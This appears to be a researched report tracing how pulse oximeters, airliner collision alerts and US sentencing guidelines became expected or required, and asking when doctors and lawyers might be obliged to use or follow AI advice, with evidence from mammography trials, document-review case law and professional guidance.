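A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually on a finger, that shines red and infrared light through the tissue. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than blood short of it. With each heartbeat, fresh blood arrives from the arteries and slightly less light gets through. The device measures that dip in each colour, which lets it ignore skin and bone because they do not pulse:

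ratio = (red dip ÷ total red light) ÷ (infrared dip ÷ total infrared light)

A ratio of about 0.5 means the blood is carrying 97 or 98 per cent of the oxygen it could hold, and a ratio of 1 means about 85 per cent. Manufacturers worked out these values by testing volunteers. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi devised the method in 1974, but American companies sold the first practical versions, between 1981 and 1983. The best-selling model beeped with each heartbeat, and the pitch fell as the oxygen level did, so an anaesthetist could hear the drop without looking up.

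In 1982 hardly anyone in North America routinely monitored oxygen with a pulse oximeter. By the end of 1986 nearly every operating theatre there had one, according to David Steward, an anaesthetist who had tested an early model and was writing from memory in Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues (2021), *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry*. But in 1987 a past president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) did not expect there to be enough machines until the end of 1988.

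Malpractice costs pushed anaesthetists towards formal rules. In the early 1980s they made up 3 per cent of the staff at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 per cent of malpractice payouts (Eichhorn, 2020, *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*). In 1982 an American television programme warned that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia. Harvard insured itself, and questions from its insurer led to a committee under John Eichhorn. The committee wrote standards that the anaesthesia department adopted in March 1985. These required basic monitoring in every operation but did not require an oximeter.

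The ASA adopted similar standards in October 1986 but only "encouraged" the use of oximeters, then made oximeters compulsory in 1989. Jeffrey Cooper, who helped to write the Harvard standards, explains in the tribute to Aoyagi that the Harvard committee left oximeters out on purpose. Nobody had yet set binding standards of this kind, and the committee wanted a list that no reasonable anaesthetist could oppose. Cooper thinks almost all anaesthetists were using oximeters by the time the ASA required them. The requirement therefore mostly confirmed existing practice and put pressure on the few who had not changed.

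The word "standards" mattered legally, and the anaesthetists chose it deliberately. Eichhorn writes that a doctor who wilfully departed from the standards and injured a patient was certain to lose in court. Obstetricians' guidance on fetal monitoring, by contrast, includes an explicit disclaimer that it is not a standard of care. The anaesthesia standards required doctors to have and consult the oximeter and to keep its tone and alarm audible.

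Insurers rewarded the change by charging Harvard's anaesthetists 33 per cent less for malpractice cover in 1989 than in 1988, and 66 per cent less in 1991 than in 1986. Eichhorn regards this as a kind of proof, since insurers would not cut prices without a reason. It is fair evidence that accidents became rarer, but the standards covered much more than oximeters. His review of about a million healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals found 11 serious accidents, ten before the standards began and one after. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for an American health agency, notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

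As with fetal monitoring, the large trial came afterwards. Danish researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. *Pulse Oximetry does not reduce post-operative complications* (1991) reported the first results, two years after the ASA's requirement. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the patients with oximeters, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and of deaths in hospital.

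The trial was too small to settle whether oximeters prevent disasters. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring*, which used insurance data to argue for compulsory monitors, estimated that insurers paid about 1.5 claims for every 10,000 anaesthetics. At that rate, the 10,400 or so patients without oximeters would have had one or two serious preventable injuries, too few for the trial to show a benefit even if oximeters prevented them all. A false alarm from an oximeter does little harm, because the anaesthetist usually just checks the tube or gives more oxygen, but one from a fetal monitor can lead to a caesarean. Under Hand's formula, an oximeter can therefore be worth requiring on much weaker evidence than a fetal monitor.

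### Carrying collision alerts

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and American officials and airlines began looking for a device that could warn pilots. An airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, killing 144 people, and a similar collision over Cerritos, a Los Angeles suburb, killed 82 in 1986. In 1987 Congress ordered airlines to fit a collision alert system, and from 30 December 1993 every airliner with more than 30 seats had to have one in American airspace.

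The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without any help from the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and it uses the delay in each reply to work out the distance. Every second it estimates how long remains before the aircraft are closest:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

At cruising height, a collision alert system calls "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before two aircraft would be closest to each other. If they are still on course to pass too close, it gives an instruction such as "climb, climb" about 35 seconds before that point. When both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

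Regulators were much less clear about what pilots should do if a controller disagreed. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, collects the rules in force in 2002. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, warned in one document against manoeuvring opposite to an alert, but in another kept the pilot's right to use his "best judgement and full authority". European guidance said pilots should follow the alert. The manufacturer's guide described the system as a back-up to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its instructions. The flight manual for the Tupolev Tu-154M, a Russian airliner, treated obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument.

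This had already caused a near-disaster. In January 2001 a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two Japan Airlines jets an instruction that conflicted with its collision alert. Albright (2012), an aviation writer, reports that the two aircraft carried 677 people and missed each other by a few metres.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both planes was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

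The traffic warning sounded in both cockpits 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. After another seven seconds, with the aircraft 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about a fifth of a mile a second, TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing.

The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, a pilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then repeated his order and told the crew the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent to him only 13 seconds before the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

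The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the alert as immediate causes. It also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's crew had reason to think the controller's instruction took priority over the alert, and he could normally see more of the traffic than they could. But he did not know that the Boeing was also descending, while the computers on the two aircraft had already coordinated their instructions.

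If the Boeing's pilots had also ignored their alert and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. The planes would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed their alerts. They collided because one crew obeyed its alert and the other obeyed the air traffic controller. A ship's master who follows routing advice benefits whatever other masters do, but a pilot who obeys a collision alert relies on the other pilot to obey as well. This makes the case for strictly requiring pilots to obey collision alerts unusually strong.

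In November 2003 ICAO changed its rules so that an alert takes precedence over a controller's instruction, according to *Überlingen*, an article on the blog of the aviation company MiGFlug. The BFU had recommended this, as had Japan's investigators in their report on the 2001 near-collision, which came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### Why the duty to follow came ten years later

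An inspector can easily check whether an aircraft has TCAS, but requiring pilots to obey it over a controller changes who is in charge, and regulators had introduced it as a back-up to the existing system. Such conflicts were also rare, because a controller had to contradict the alert within the same half-minute. Europe made the equipment compulsory only from January 2000, with exceptions until September 2001, so many crews there had used it only briefly before the Überlingen collision.

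The ten-year gap applies to the international rule. Albright says pilots were already supposed to follow the alert under American rules. Under guidance from October 2001, they were supposed to respond immediately unless that would endanger the flight or they could definitely see the other aircraft. American pilots may therefore have had something close to a duty to follow the alert before 2003, but it could not protect them from a foreign crew that did the opposite.

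### The federal sentencing guidelines

American federal judges could once choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and similar offenders could receive very different terms. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in 1987. The guidelines are a grid of 43 levels for the seriousness of the crime and six categories for the offender's record, and each square gives a range in months. Judges had to sentence within that range unless the case had an unusual feature that the Commission had not adequately considered.

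More than 200 federal judges held the federal sentencing guidelines unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989. In 2003 Congress tightened them further by telling appeals courts to give no weight to a trial judge's reasons for sentencing outside the guideline range.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended judges' duty to follow the sentencing guidelines in *United States v. Booker* (2005). According to the opinion, a jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, after evidence that he had 92.5 grams. With his criminal record, the guidelines set a range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then decided, on the balance of probabilities, that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. This raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

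The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees trial by jury. The Court had ruled in 2000 that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact except a previous conviction that raises the maximum sentence. In 2004 it defined that maximum as the longest sentence a judge could impose on the jury's findings alone. Because the guidelines were binding, Booker's maximum was 262 months, and the judge had exceeded it using facts that no jury had found. If the guidelines had been advisory, his maximum would have been the life term in the drug statute, and the judge could have found the extra facts himself. The constitutional problem therefore arose because judges had to follow the guidelines.

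A different majority of the justices chose the remedy. They struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, along with the strict rule for appeals. They could have kept the guidelines binding and had juries decide the extra facts, but they thought Congress would not have wanted such a complicated system. Judges must still work out the range and consider it, but they may choose another sentence if it is reasonable.

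### How far sentences moved

Average sentences hardly changed at first. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on the Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker* (2012) gives an average of 53 months for May 2003 to June 2004 and 54 months for the nearly three years after the ruling. The average fell to 49 months for December 2007 to September 2011, partly because the courts were handling more immigration cases, which bring shorter sentences.

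The share of sentences inside the guideline range fell from roughly 70 per cent just before *Booker* to 53.9 per cent in 2007–11. Prosecutors had asked for many of the lower sentences. Judges went below the range on their own initiative in about 5 per cent of cases before the ruling and 17.4 per cent in 2007–11. Those sentences were about 40 per cent below the bottom of the range, much as before.

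In the 2025 fiscal year, 51.5 per cent of sentences fell within the guideline range, up from a low of 41.9 per cent in 2022, according to the latest figures in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. Immigration cases, which were 38 per cent of all cases, account for much of that share. Of these, 70 per cent ended within the range, compared with about 40 per cent of other cases.

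Judges followed the guidelines least where they seem to have thought them too harsh. Sentences for drug trafficking still rose and fell with the guidelines after *Booker*, but in child pornography cases that did not involve making the images, judges acting on their own went below the range more often than they stayed within it. Differences between judges also grew. In some districts, judges with similar caseloads differed by 30 per cent or more in how often they went below the range without a request from prosecutors. The gap between the sentences of Black men and similar white men was widest in 2007–11, although the Commission did not conclude that judges were discriminating.

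The Commission wanted Congress to strengthen the guidelines again. Most federal judges preferred them to be advisory, according to the law review article *Booker Rules*. Congress has not made them binding again, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) still describes them as the starting point for every federal sentence.

### The five dates

| | Pulse oximeters in American anaesthesia | Collision alerts on airliners | Federal sentencing guidelines |
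|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | The profession, backed by insurers and courts | Regulators | Congress, through the appeals courts |
| Triggering event | Malpractice payouts in the early 1980s | Cerritos, 1986, for carrying them; Überlingen, 2002, for following them | Concern about unequal sentences, leading to the 1984 law |
| First use | 1981–83 | Late 1980s | 1987 |
| First controlled evidence | 1991 | None known | None known |
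| Majority use | 1986–88 | By 1993 in the United States | 1989 |
| Expected use | 1989 | 1987 to carry, 2003 to follow | 1987 |
| Penalised refusal | About 1990, through insurance premiums | 1993 for not carrying; uncertain for not following | By 1989 |
| Reversal | None | None | 2005, from following to consulting |

The date when anesthesiologists began to face a penalty for not using an oximeter is approximate, because no particular lawsuit marks the change. In 1990 the ASA's leaders told members that using oximeters might bring significant savings on insurance, so those who did without could expect to pay more.

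The process can be faster than the five main histories suggest. In these three cases, a single national body could set a rule for everyone, as the transplant network did with MELD. Anaesthetists also wanted the oximeter before anyone required it, so their society met little resistance.

The difference in speed depends partly on where the count begins. Oximeters took 15 years to become compulsory if the count starts with Aoyagi's invention in 1974. American airlines had to carry collision alerts 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision prompted the search for a warning system, the same wait as for credit scoring.

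## AI advice in medicine and law, 2012 to 2026: who uses it and what professions require

Medical and legal bodies can set rules for their members, as the American anaesthetists' society did with pulse oximeters. By December 2026, though, they had mostly told doctors and lawyers to check what AI produces rather than requiring them to use it. The closest thing to a requirement to use AI concerns software that sorts documents for large lawsuits in England.

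### Doctors and radiology departments

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), answered by 1,692 American doctors in January and February, found that 72 per cent used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48 per cent in 2024. The association's press release put the share at 81 per cent, but that includes the 9 per cent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

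Most of this use is paperwork.

| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Recording billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
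| Helping with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Research summaries are hard to classify, because a doctor who asks which drug the guidelines recommend, and then prescribes it, has taken advice on the decision itself. OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers such questions, estimates that 40 per cent of American doctors use the tool daily (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). That looks high, since only 39 per cent of the doctors surveyed used any AI for research summaries.

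Doctors do not always benefit from access to good advice. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with either GPT-4 or only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points above the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but the trial suggests that doctors did not make full use of an aid that outperformed them.

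When asked which regulatory change would most increase their trust in AI, doctors on average ranked clear liability rules first. Two American lawyers warned in *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (Physicians Practice, 2026) that juries may one day compare a doctor who works without AI with one who uses it.

Radiology departments use AI more to help with decisions than with paperwork. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75 per cent of British departments used AI in 2025, up from 69 per cent in 2024. In 58 per cent of departments AI pointed out features on scans, but only 11 per cent used it to draft reports. *What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report*, a summary by the software vendor RT Medical, reports that half of 215 breast radiologists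 surveyed in the United States used AI to detect cancer, and that they thought it helped less than they had expected.

### The MASAI trial

AI reading of screening mammograms is the best-tested of these uses. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show any sign of cancer. Software that could identify which mammograms need only one reader would save a lot of work.

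The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. A radiologist therefore saw every image and could disagree with the software, but the software's score alone determined whether a second radiologist looked.

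The AI method cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. The main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results.

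| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the AI method was no more than 20 per cent worse. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the method passed, though only just. AusDoc's headline about a 12 per cent cut overstates the result, because chance could easily explain the difference between about 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. The increase in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance, but finding harmless tumours would also raise that share.

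The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48. The trial did not show whether fewer women died. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its cost analysis was unfinished. Jessie Gommers told the Taipei Times (2026) that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

Caution is reasonable because hospitals have bought mammogram software too early in the past. The American regulator approved the first such program in 1998, Medicare later paid extra for using it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 a comparison of more than 600,000 mammograms found it had not made radiologists more accurate. A *Lancet* comment reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026) in France refers to these "disappointing outcomes". The MASAI trial tested the newer software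 far better than anyone had tested the old software.

### What screening programmes expect

No national screening programme appears to require AI reading. Some regions have adopted it on their own, including the Danish region around Copenhagen, which has used AI since 2021 to choose which mammograms need to be read by only one radiologist.

As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest AI support where two radiologists read each mammogram, but suggest against replacing two radiologists with one who has AI support. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. MASAI's method falls between them, because it used one radiologist for most women and two for those at highest risk.

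At the end of 2025, ten Italian scientific societies suggested using AI to select which mammograms need two readers, partly because many regions lack the radiologists to invite women in their late forties and early seventies for screening. Silvia Deandrea, who heads the Italian screening group, called the recommendations "non-binding" in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*.

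Writing in *ESR Essentials* for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) called AI tools optional and advised that radiologists may overrule them without explaining why in the report. This guidance came before the MASAI trial's final results. American obstetricians have been more cautious, advising against relying primarily on computerised readings of fetal heart tracings.

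Britain is running a larger trial before it decides whether to use AI in breast screening. The EDITH trial opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It randomises whole clinic days and tests AI both as the second reader and as a way to choose which images need a second reader, according to the ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. At least one radiologist will still read every image. The National Health Service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the present method, according to 张's Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). England therefore seems unlikely to introduce a national requirement before about 2030. Norway also keeps two radiologists while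 it runs its own randomised trial, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*.

### Software that sorts documents for lawsuits

Each side in an American lawsuit must hand over documents relevant to the case, a process called discovery (disclosure in England). A large company may have millions of emails to search. With technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from those marks to rank the rest. In a later version, lawyers continually review the highest-ranked documents and the software learns from each new decision, so the first sample matters less.

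In 2011 Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, compared software-assisted review with reading every document, using material from a research competition. On average the software-assisted teams found about 77 per cent of the relevant documents, and people who read everything found about 59 per cent. The comparison used only the two most successful software-assisted teams, one of them Cormack's own, so it shows what the method can do when experts use it.

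Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, was the first judge to approve the use of software trained to review documents, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, according to Bloomberg BNA. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in 2015, he wrote that it was "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would let a party use the software on its own documents. The law firm Steptoe noted that it remained unsettled how much the two sides had to tell each other about the samples used to train it.

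Courts also had to decide whether to force the software on a party that did not want it. Judges had refused when the party had already spent more than $1 million on another method. Pauline Hyles, who was suing New York City for discrimination, made her request before the city had spent much, if anything. The city preferred keyword searches, objecting to the software's cost and doubting that the two sides could agree on a training sample.

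Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, thought the software was the best and most efficient tool for most cases and would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. Under a widely used set of principles for electronic discovery, the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them, and the law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, not the best possible one. The savings were also smaller than usual, because the city's salaried lawyers would review the documents. Peck added that the software might one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but "We are not there yet".

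After the barges sank, Learned Hand blamed the tug owner for lacking a radio, whereas Peck was deciding in advance what a party must do. Peck left open that the city might have to redo its search if Hyles could later show that it had missed too much.

### Court practice since Hyles

American judges have generally followed Peck. Later in 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California refused to make Pfizer use the software in litigation over Viagra. In January 2020 a court-appointed official handling discovery disputes in a case about Mercedes-Benz emissions also let the company use search terms. But he warned that he would not look favourably on complaints about the cost of its searches, since the company had turned down a method that courts widely accepted as cheaper. That comes close to penalising refusal, because a party that declines the software may lose its best argument for handing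 over fewer documents.

English courts have gone further. A commentator on ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, thought that an English judge would have granted Hyles's request. Since 2019, rules for the main English business courts have required the parties to consider the software. They may decide against it but should explain why, particularly when they have more than 50,000 documents to review. Canadian doctors likewise had to give reasons when they ordered a head scan outside the rule. Courts can enforce this more easily than hospitals could, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to complain.

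### Generative AI and lawyers' ethics rules

Recent figures are harder to find for lawyers than for doctors. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2024. A Thomson Reuters survey in 2025 found that 26 per cent of legal organisations used generative AI, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Both shares are probably much higher by now. Research, summaries and document review were among the most common uses. These tasks affect decisions more directly than a doctor's billing codes do, because a missed precedent can change the advice a client gets.

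In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A competent lawyer must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as closely as the task requires. She needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that may learn from it, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. If she bills by the hour, she may charge only for the time she spends, so a faster tool reduces the bill.

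The opinion does not require lawyers to use AI, but the committee, like Peck, thought they might eventually have to in order to do certain tasks competently. In the meantime, it expected them to know enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice, which is a weaker duty than having to consult them. In February 2025, the Texas bar's ethics committee issued similar advice on checking output and protecting client confidences.

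The penalties so far have fallen on lawyers who relied on AI too much. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Two years later the High Court in London warned that lawyers who put fictitious cases before a court could be referred to their regulator or face contempt proceedings.

### Laws that require a human decision

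Some legislatures have forbidden reliance on AI alone. Since January 2025, a California law has barred health insurers from denying, delaying or reducing care on medical grounds solely because of an algorithm. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. An Arizona law with a similar aim took effect in July 2026. In August 2025, Illinois went further and prohibited anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work.

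The insurance laws rule out a duty to follow AI, at least when it recommends refusing care, but they allow a duty to consult it. They may also be less effective than they appear, because a doctor who approves hundreds of recommended refusals a day could satisfy the wording without using much judgment.

EU data protection law generally protects people from important decisions made by automated processing alone. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit bureau's score could itself be such a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. A decision may therefore count as automated even when a person signs it, if that person nearly always defers to the automated result.

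The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date should apply to most software that reads mammograms.

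Like the SOLAS rule for ships' masters, the Act protects the power to override but does not settle who is liable if the override turns out badly.

### The five dates

| | AI reading of mammograms | Chatbots for diagnosis | Document-review software | Generative AI in legal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | By 2021 | About 2023 | Before 2012 | About 2023 |
| First controlled evidence | 2023 | 2024 | 2011 | 2023 |
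| Majority use | Uncertain | Not by early 2026 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Expected use | Not yet | Not yet | 2019, for large reviews in England | Not yet |
| Penalised refusal | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The mammogram dates cover only the newer software, and 2023 is the year the MASAI researchers published their first results. The legal evidence from 2023 comes from an experiment in which law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but their work was only slightly better. The majority date for chatbots relies on the American survey, in which 17 per cent of doctors used any kind of AI to help with diagnosis.

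None of the four has become obligatory yet, so we know only the minimum wait for each. The longest is for document-review software, at least 14 years since Peck first approved it, even though the judge who did most to promote it believed that it worked better than the alternative.

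## Could refusing AI advice be negligent today?

No court seems to have held a doctor, lawyer or other professional negligent for declining to use AI or for rejecting its advice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in July 2026 that few cases about harm from AI had reached the courts, the Law Gazette reported. A claim brought today would usually fail, because professional bodies do not yet expect their members to use AI, and judges give great weight to those expectations. Lawyers disagree about what should happen once an AI system clearly gives better advice than the professional who ignores it.

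### The argument that courts will require AI

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by two law professors and a computer scientist, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, makes the fullest case for a coming duty. It assumes that a machine-learning system will some day diagnose some condition measurably better than doctors do. That means the system misses fewer cases, raises fewer false alarms, or both, by more than chance could explain, without doing worse on either.

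Their next premise is that courts raise the standard of care as technology improves. By 2009 almost half the American states judged doctors by what was reasonable rather than by custom. In 1910 a Washington State court would not treat failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, because witnesses said doctors took X-rays only as a matter of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for emergency crews in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use.

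Froomkin and colleagues also expect AI to meet fewer obstacles than most new medical technology. A hospital can send a scan to a distant computer, so it does not have to buy a machine or train surgeons in a new technique. Even a costly device can become standard if many patients share it, as MRI scanners did at up to $3 million each.

They conclude from these premises that a doctor or hospital that lacks the better system without a good excuse will be negligent when a patient is misdiagnosed. States that judge care by what is reasonable would reach this point once the evidence was clear, and states that still defer to custom would do so once most specialists used AI. Insurers and hospitals would then insist on AI everywhere.

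A duty to follow an AI system's advice goes further than a duty to have the system and consult it. If the system alone is much more accurate than the doctor, Froomkin and colleagues write, a doctor who overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk". They think courts should expect the use of both a doctor and the system as long as the two together do better than the system alone. Once the doctor adds nothing, using the system alone would meet the standard of care.

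The argument is weakest where it moves from better accuracy to a legal duty. Defibrillators became standard when an American Heart Association working group endorsed them, and Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that screening newborns for the metabolic disease PKU spread mostly because state laws required it. In both cases an institution acted first. The Swedish mammography trial nearly meets Froomkin and colleagues' definition of "better". No national screening programme appears to require its method, but the final results are less than a year old.

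### Loss of skill

Froomkin and colleagues worry that the duty they predict could eventually make diagnosis worse. A hospital that pays for both AI and doctors will want to save money by employing fewer doctors. Each remaining doctor then checks more cases less carefully but is still liable for mistakes. Students avoid the specialty, and after a generation few people can do the work without AI.

This matters for diagnostic AI too, because developers trained the systems of 2019 largely on images that expert doctors had labelled. If a manufacturer releases a sharper scanner, its images need new labels, and the experts who could provide them may be gone. Sometimes an old system can label the new images. For example, a clinic can photograph the same mole with an old camera and a new one, then attach the old system's diagnosis to the new picture. But doing this with CT scans would expose thousands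 of patients to a second dose of radiation.

The danger grows if AI also chooses the treatment. Suppose a system always mistakes one disease for another and doctors always treat patients for the wrong one. The records will contain hardly any patients who received the right treatment, so the system and its supervisors may never detect the mistake.

There is some evidence that doctors' skills decline after they start using AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. The predicted collapse in demand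 for specialists has not happened in radiology. Italian screening programmes, for example, are short of staff. Training methods also need far fewer labelled images for each task than they did in 2019, which weakens the argument about data.

The legal difficulty would remain even without the data problem. Froomkin and colleagues accept that a doctor who relied on a plainly absurd AI diagnosis would still be negligent, so courts would still demand a diagnostic skill that the duty to use AI had helped to erode. They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor, but admit that this would be expensive because patients or insurers would have to pay for both the doctor and the AI.

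### Why better average accuracy may not be enough

Berz accepts that an English doctor could in principle be liable for not using a good AI system, but she denies that the system's accuracy alone creates a duty. A clinical trial compares the system with the average doctor, and the doctor being sued may be better than average. To show that the doctor should have deferred, the patient would need evidence that the system was more reliable than that particular doctor for similar patients, and almost nobody has such evidence.

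Doctors also often cannot judge how much to trust a system. They learn less from a system's approval as a medical device than from a drug's approval, and they rarely know which patients' records the developer used. Berz cites research in which models that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients failed to recognise up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

She therefore sets three conditions for a duty to use AI. A regulator must have approved the system. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the National Health Service, must have endorsed it. And doctors must know what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. When all three hold, a doctor who does not use it should have to explain why. The doctor could say that the system was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or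 that the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be an acceptable reason.

Berz adds that a doctor can have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor can find out, in clinical terms, what led to it. A cancer risk of 0.72 alone would not be enough, but the same figure with the lump's size and growth rate might be.

The endorsement condition fits how English judges already use guidelines. The demand for an explanation is harder to defend. Airline pilots must obey collision alerts that give no reasons, and anaesthetists trust oximeters calibrated in tests on volunteers. An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive, and Berz concedes that such tools may overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. A doctor would probably learn more from the system's results on similar patients than from an explanation.

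The disagreement arises partly because Froomkin and colleagues predict what American courts will do, while Berz argues about what English courts should do. She also leaves out chatbots and other generative AI, which many doctors now use. NICE would find it hard to endorse a general chatbot whose maker replaces it every few months.

### When the AI is worse for some patients

The two positions differ most clearly when a system is better on average but worse for one group. Suppose doctors and an AI system each examine 1,000 patients with cancer and raise the same number of false alarms among healthy people (all figures here are invented).

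| | Cancers | Doctors miss | The AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 900 | 180 (20%) | 90 (10%) |
| Smaller group | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

The system misses 70 fewer cancers overall, so it is superior by Froomkin and colleagues' definition. But it misses 20 more in the smaller group, which might be an ethnic minority or people with an unusual form of the disease.

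If everyone knows this, the positions nearly agree. Doctors should use the system for most patients and their own judgment for the smaller group, which lowers the total to 110, less than with either method alone. Froomkin and colleagues suggest warning doctors about such groups, and Berz would treat a patient's membership in the group as a good reason to override the system. She adds that an English doctor who planned to use the system anyway might have to tell a patient in the group about the higher risk.

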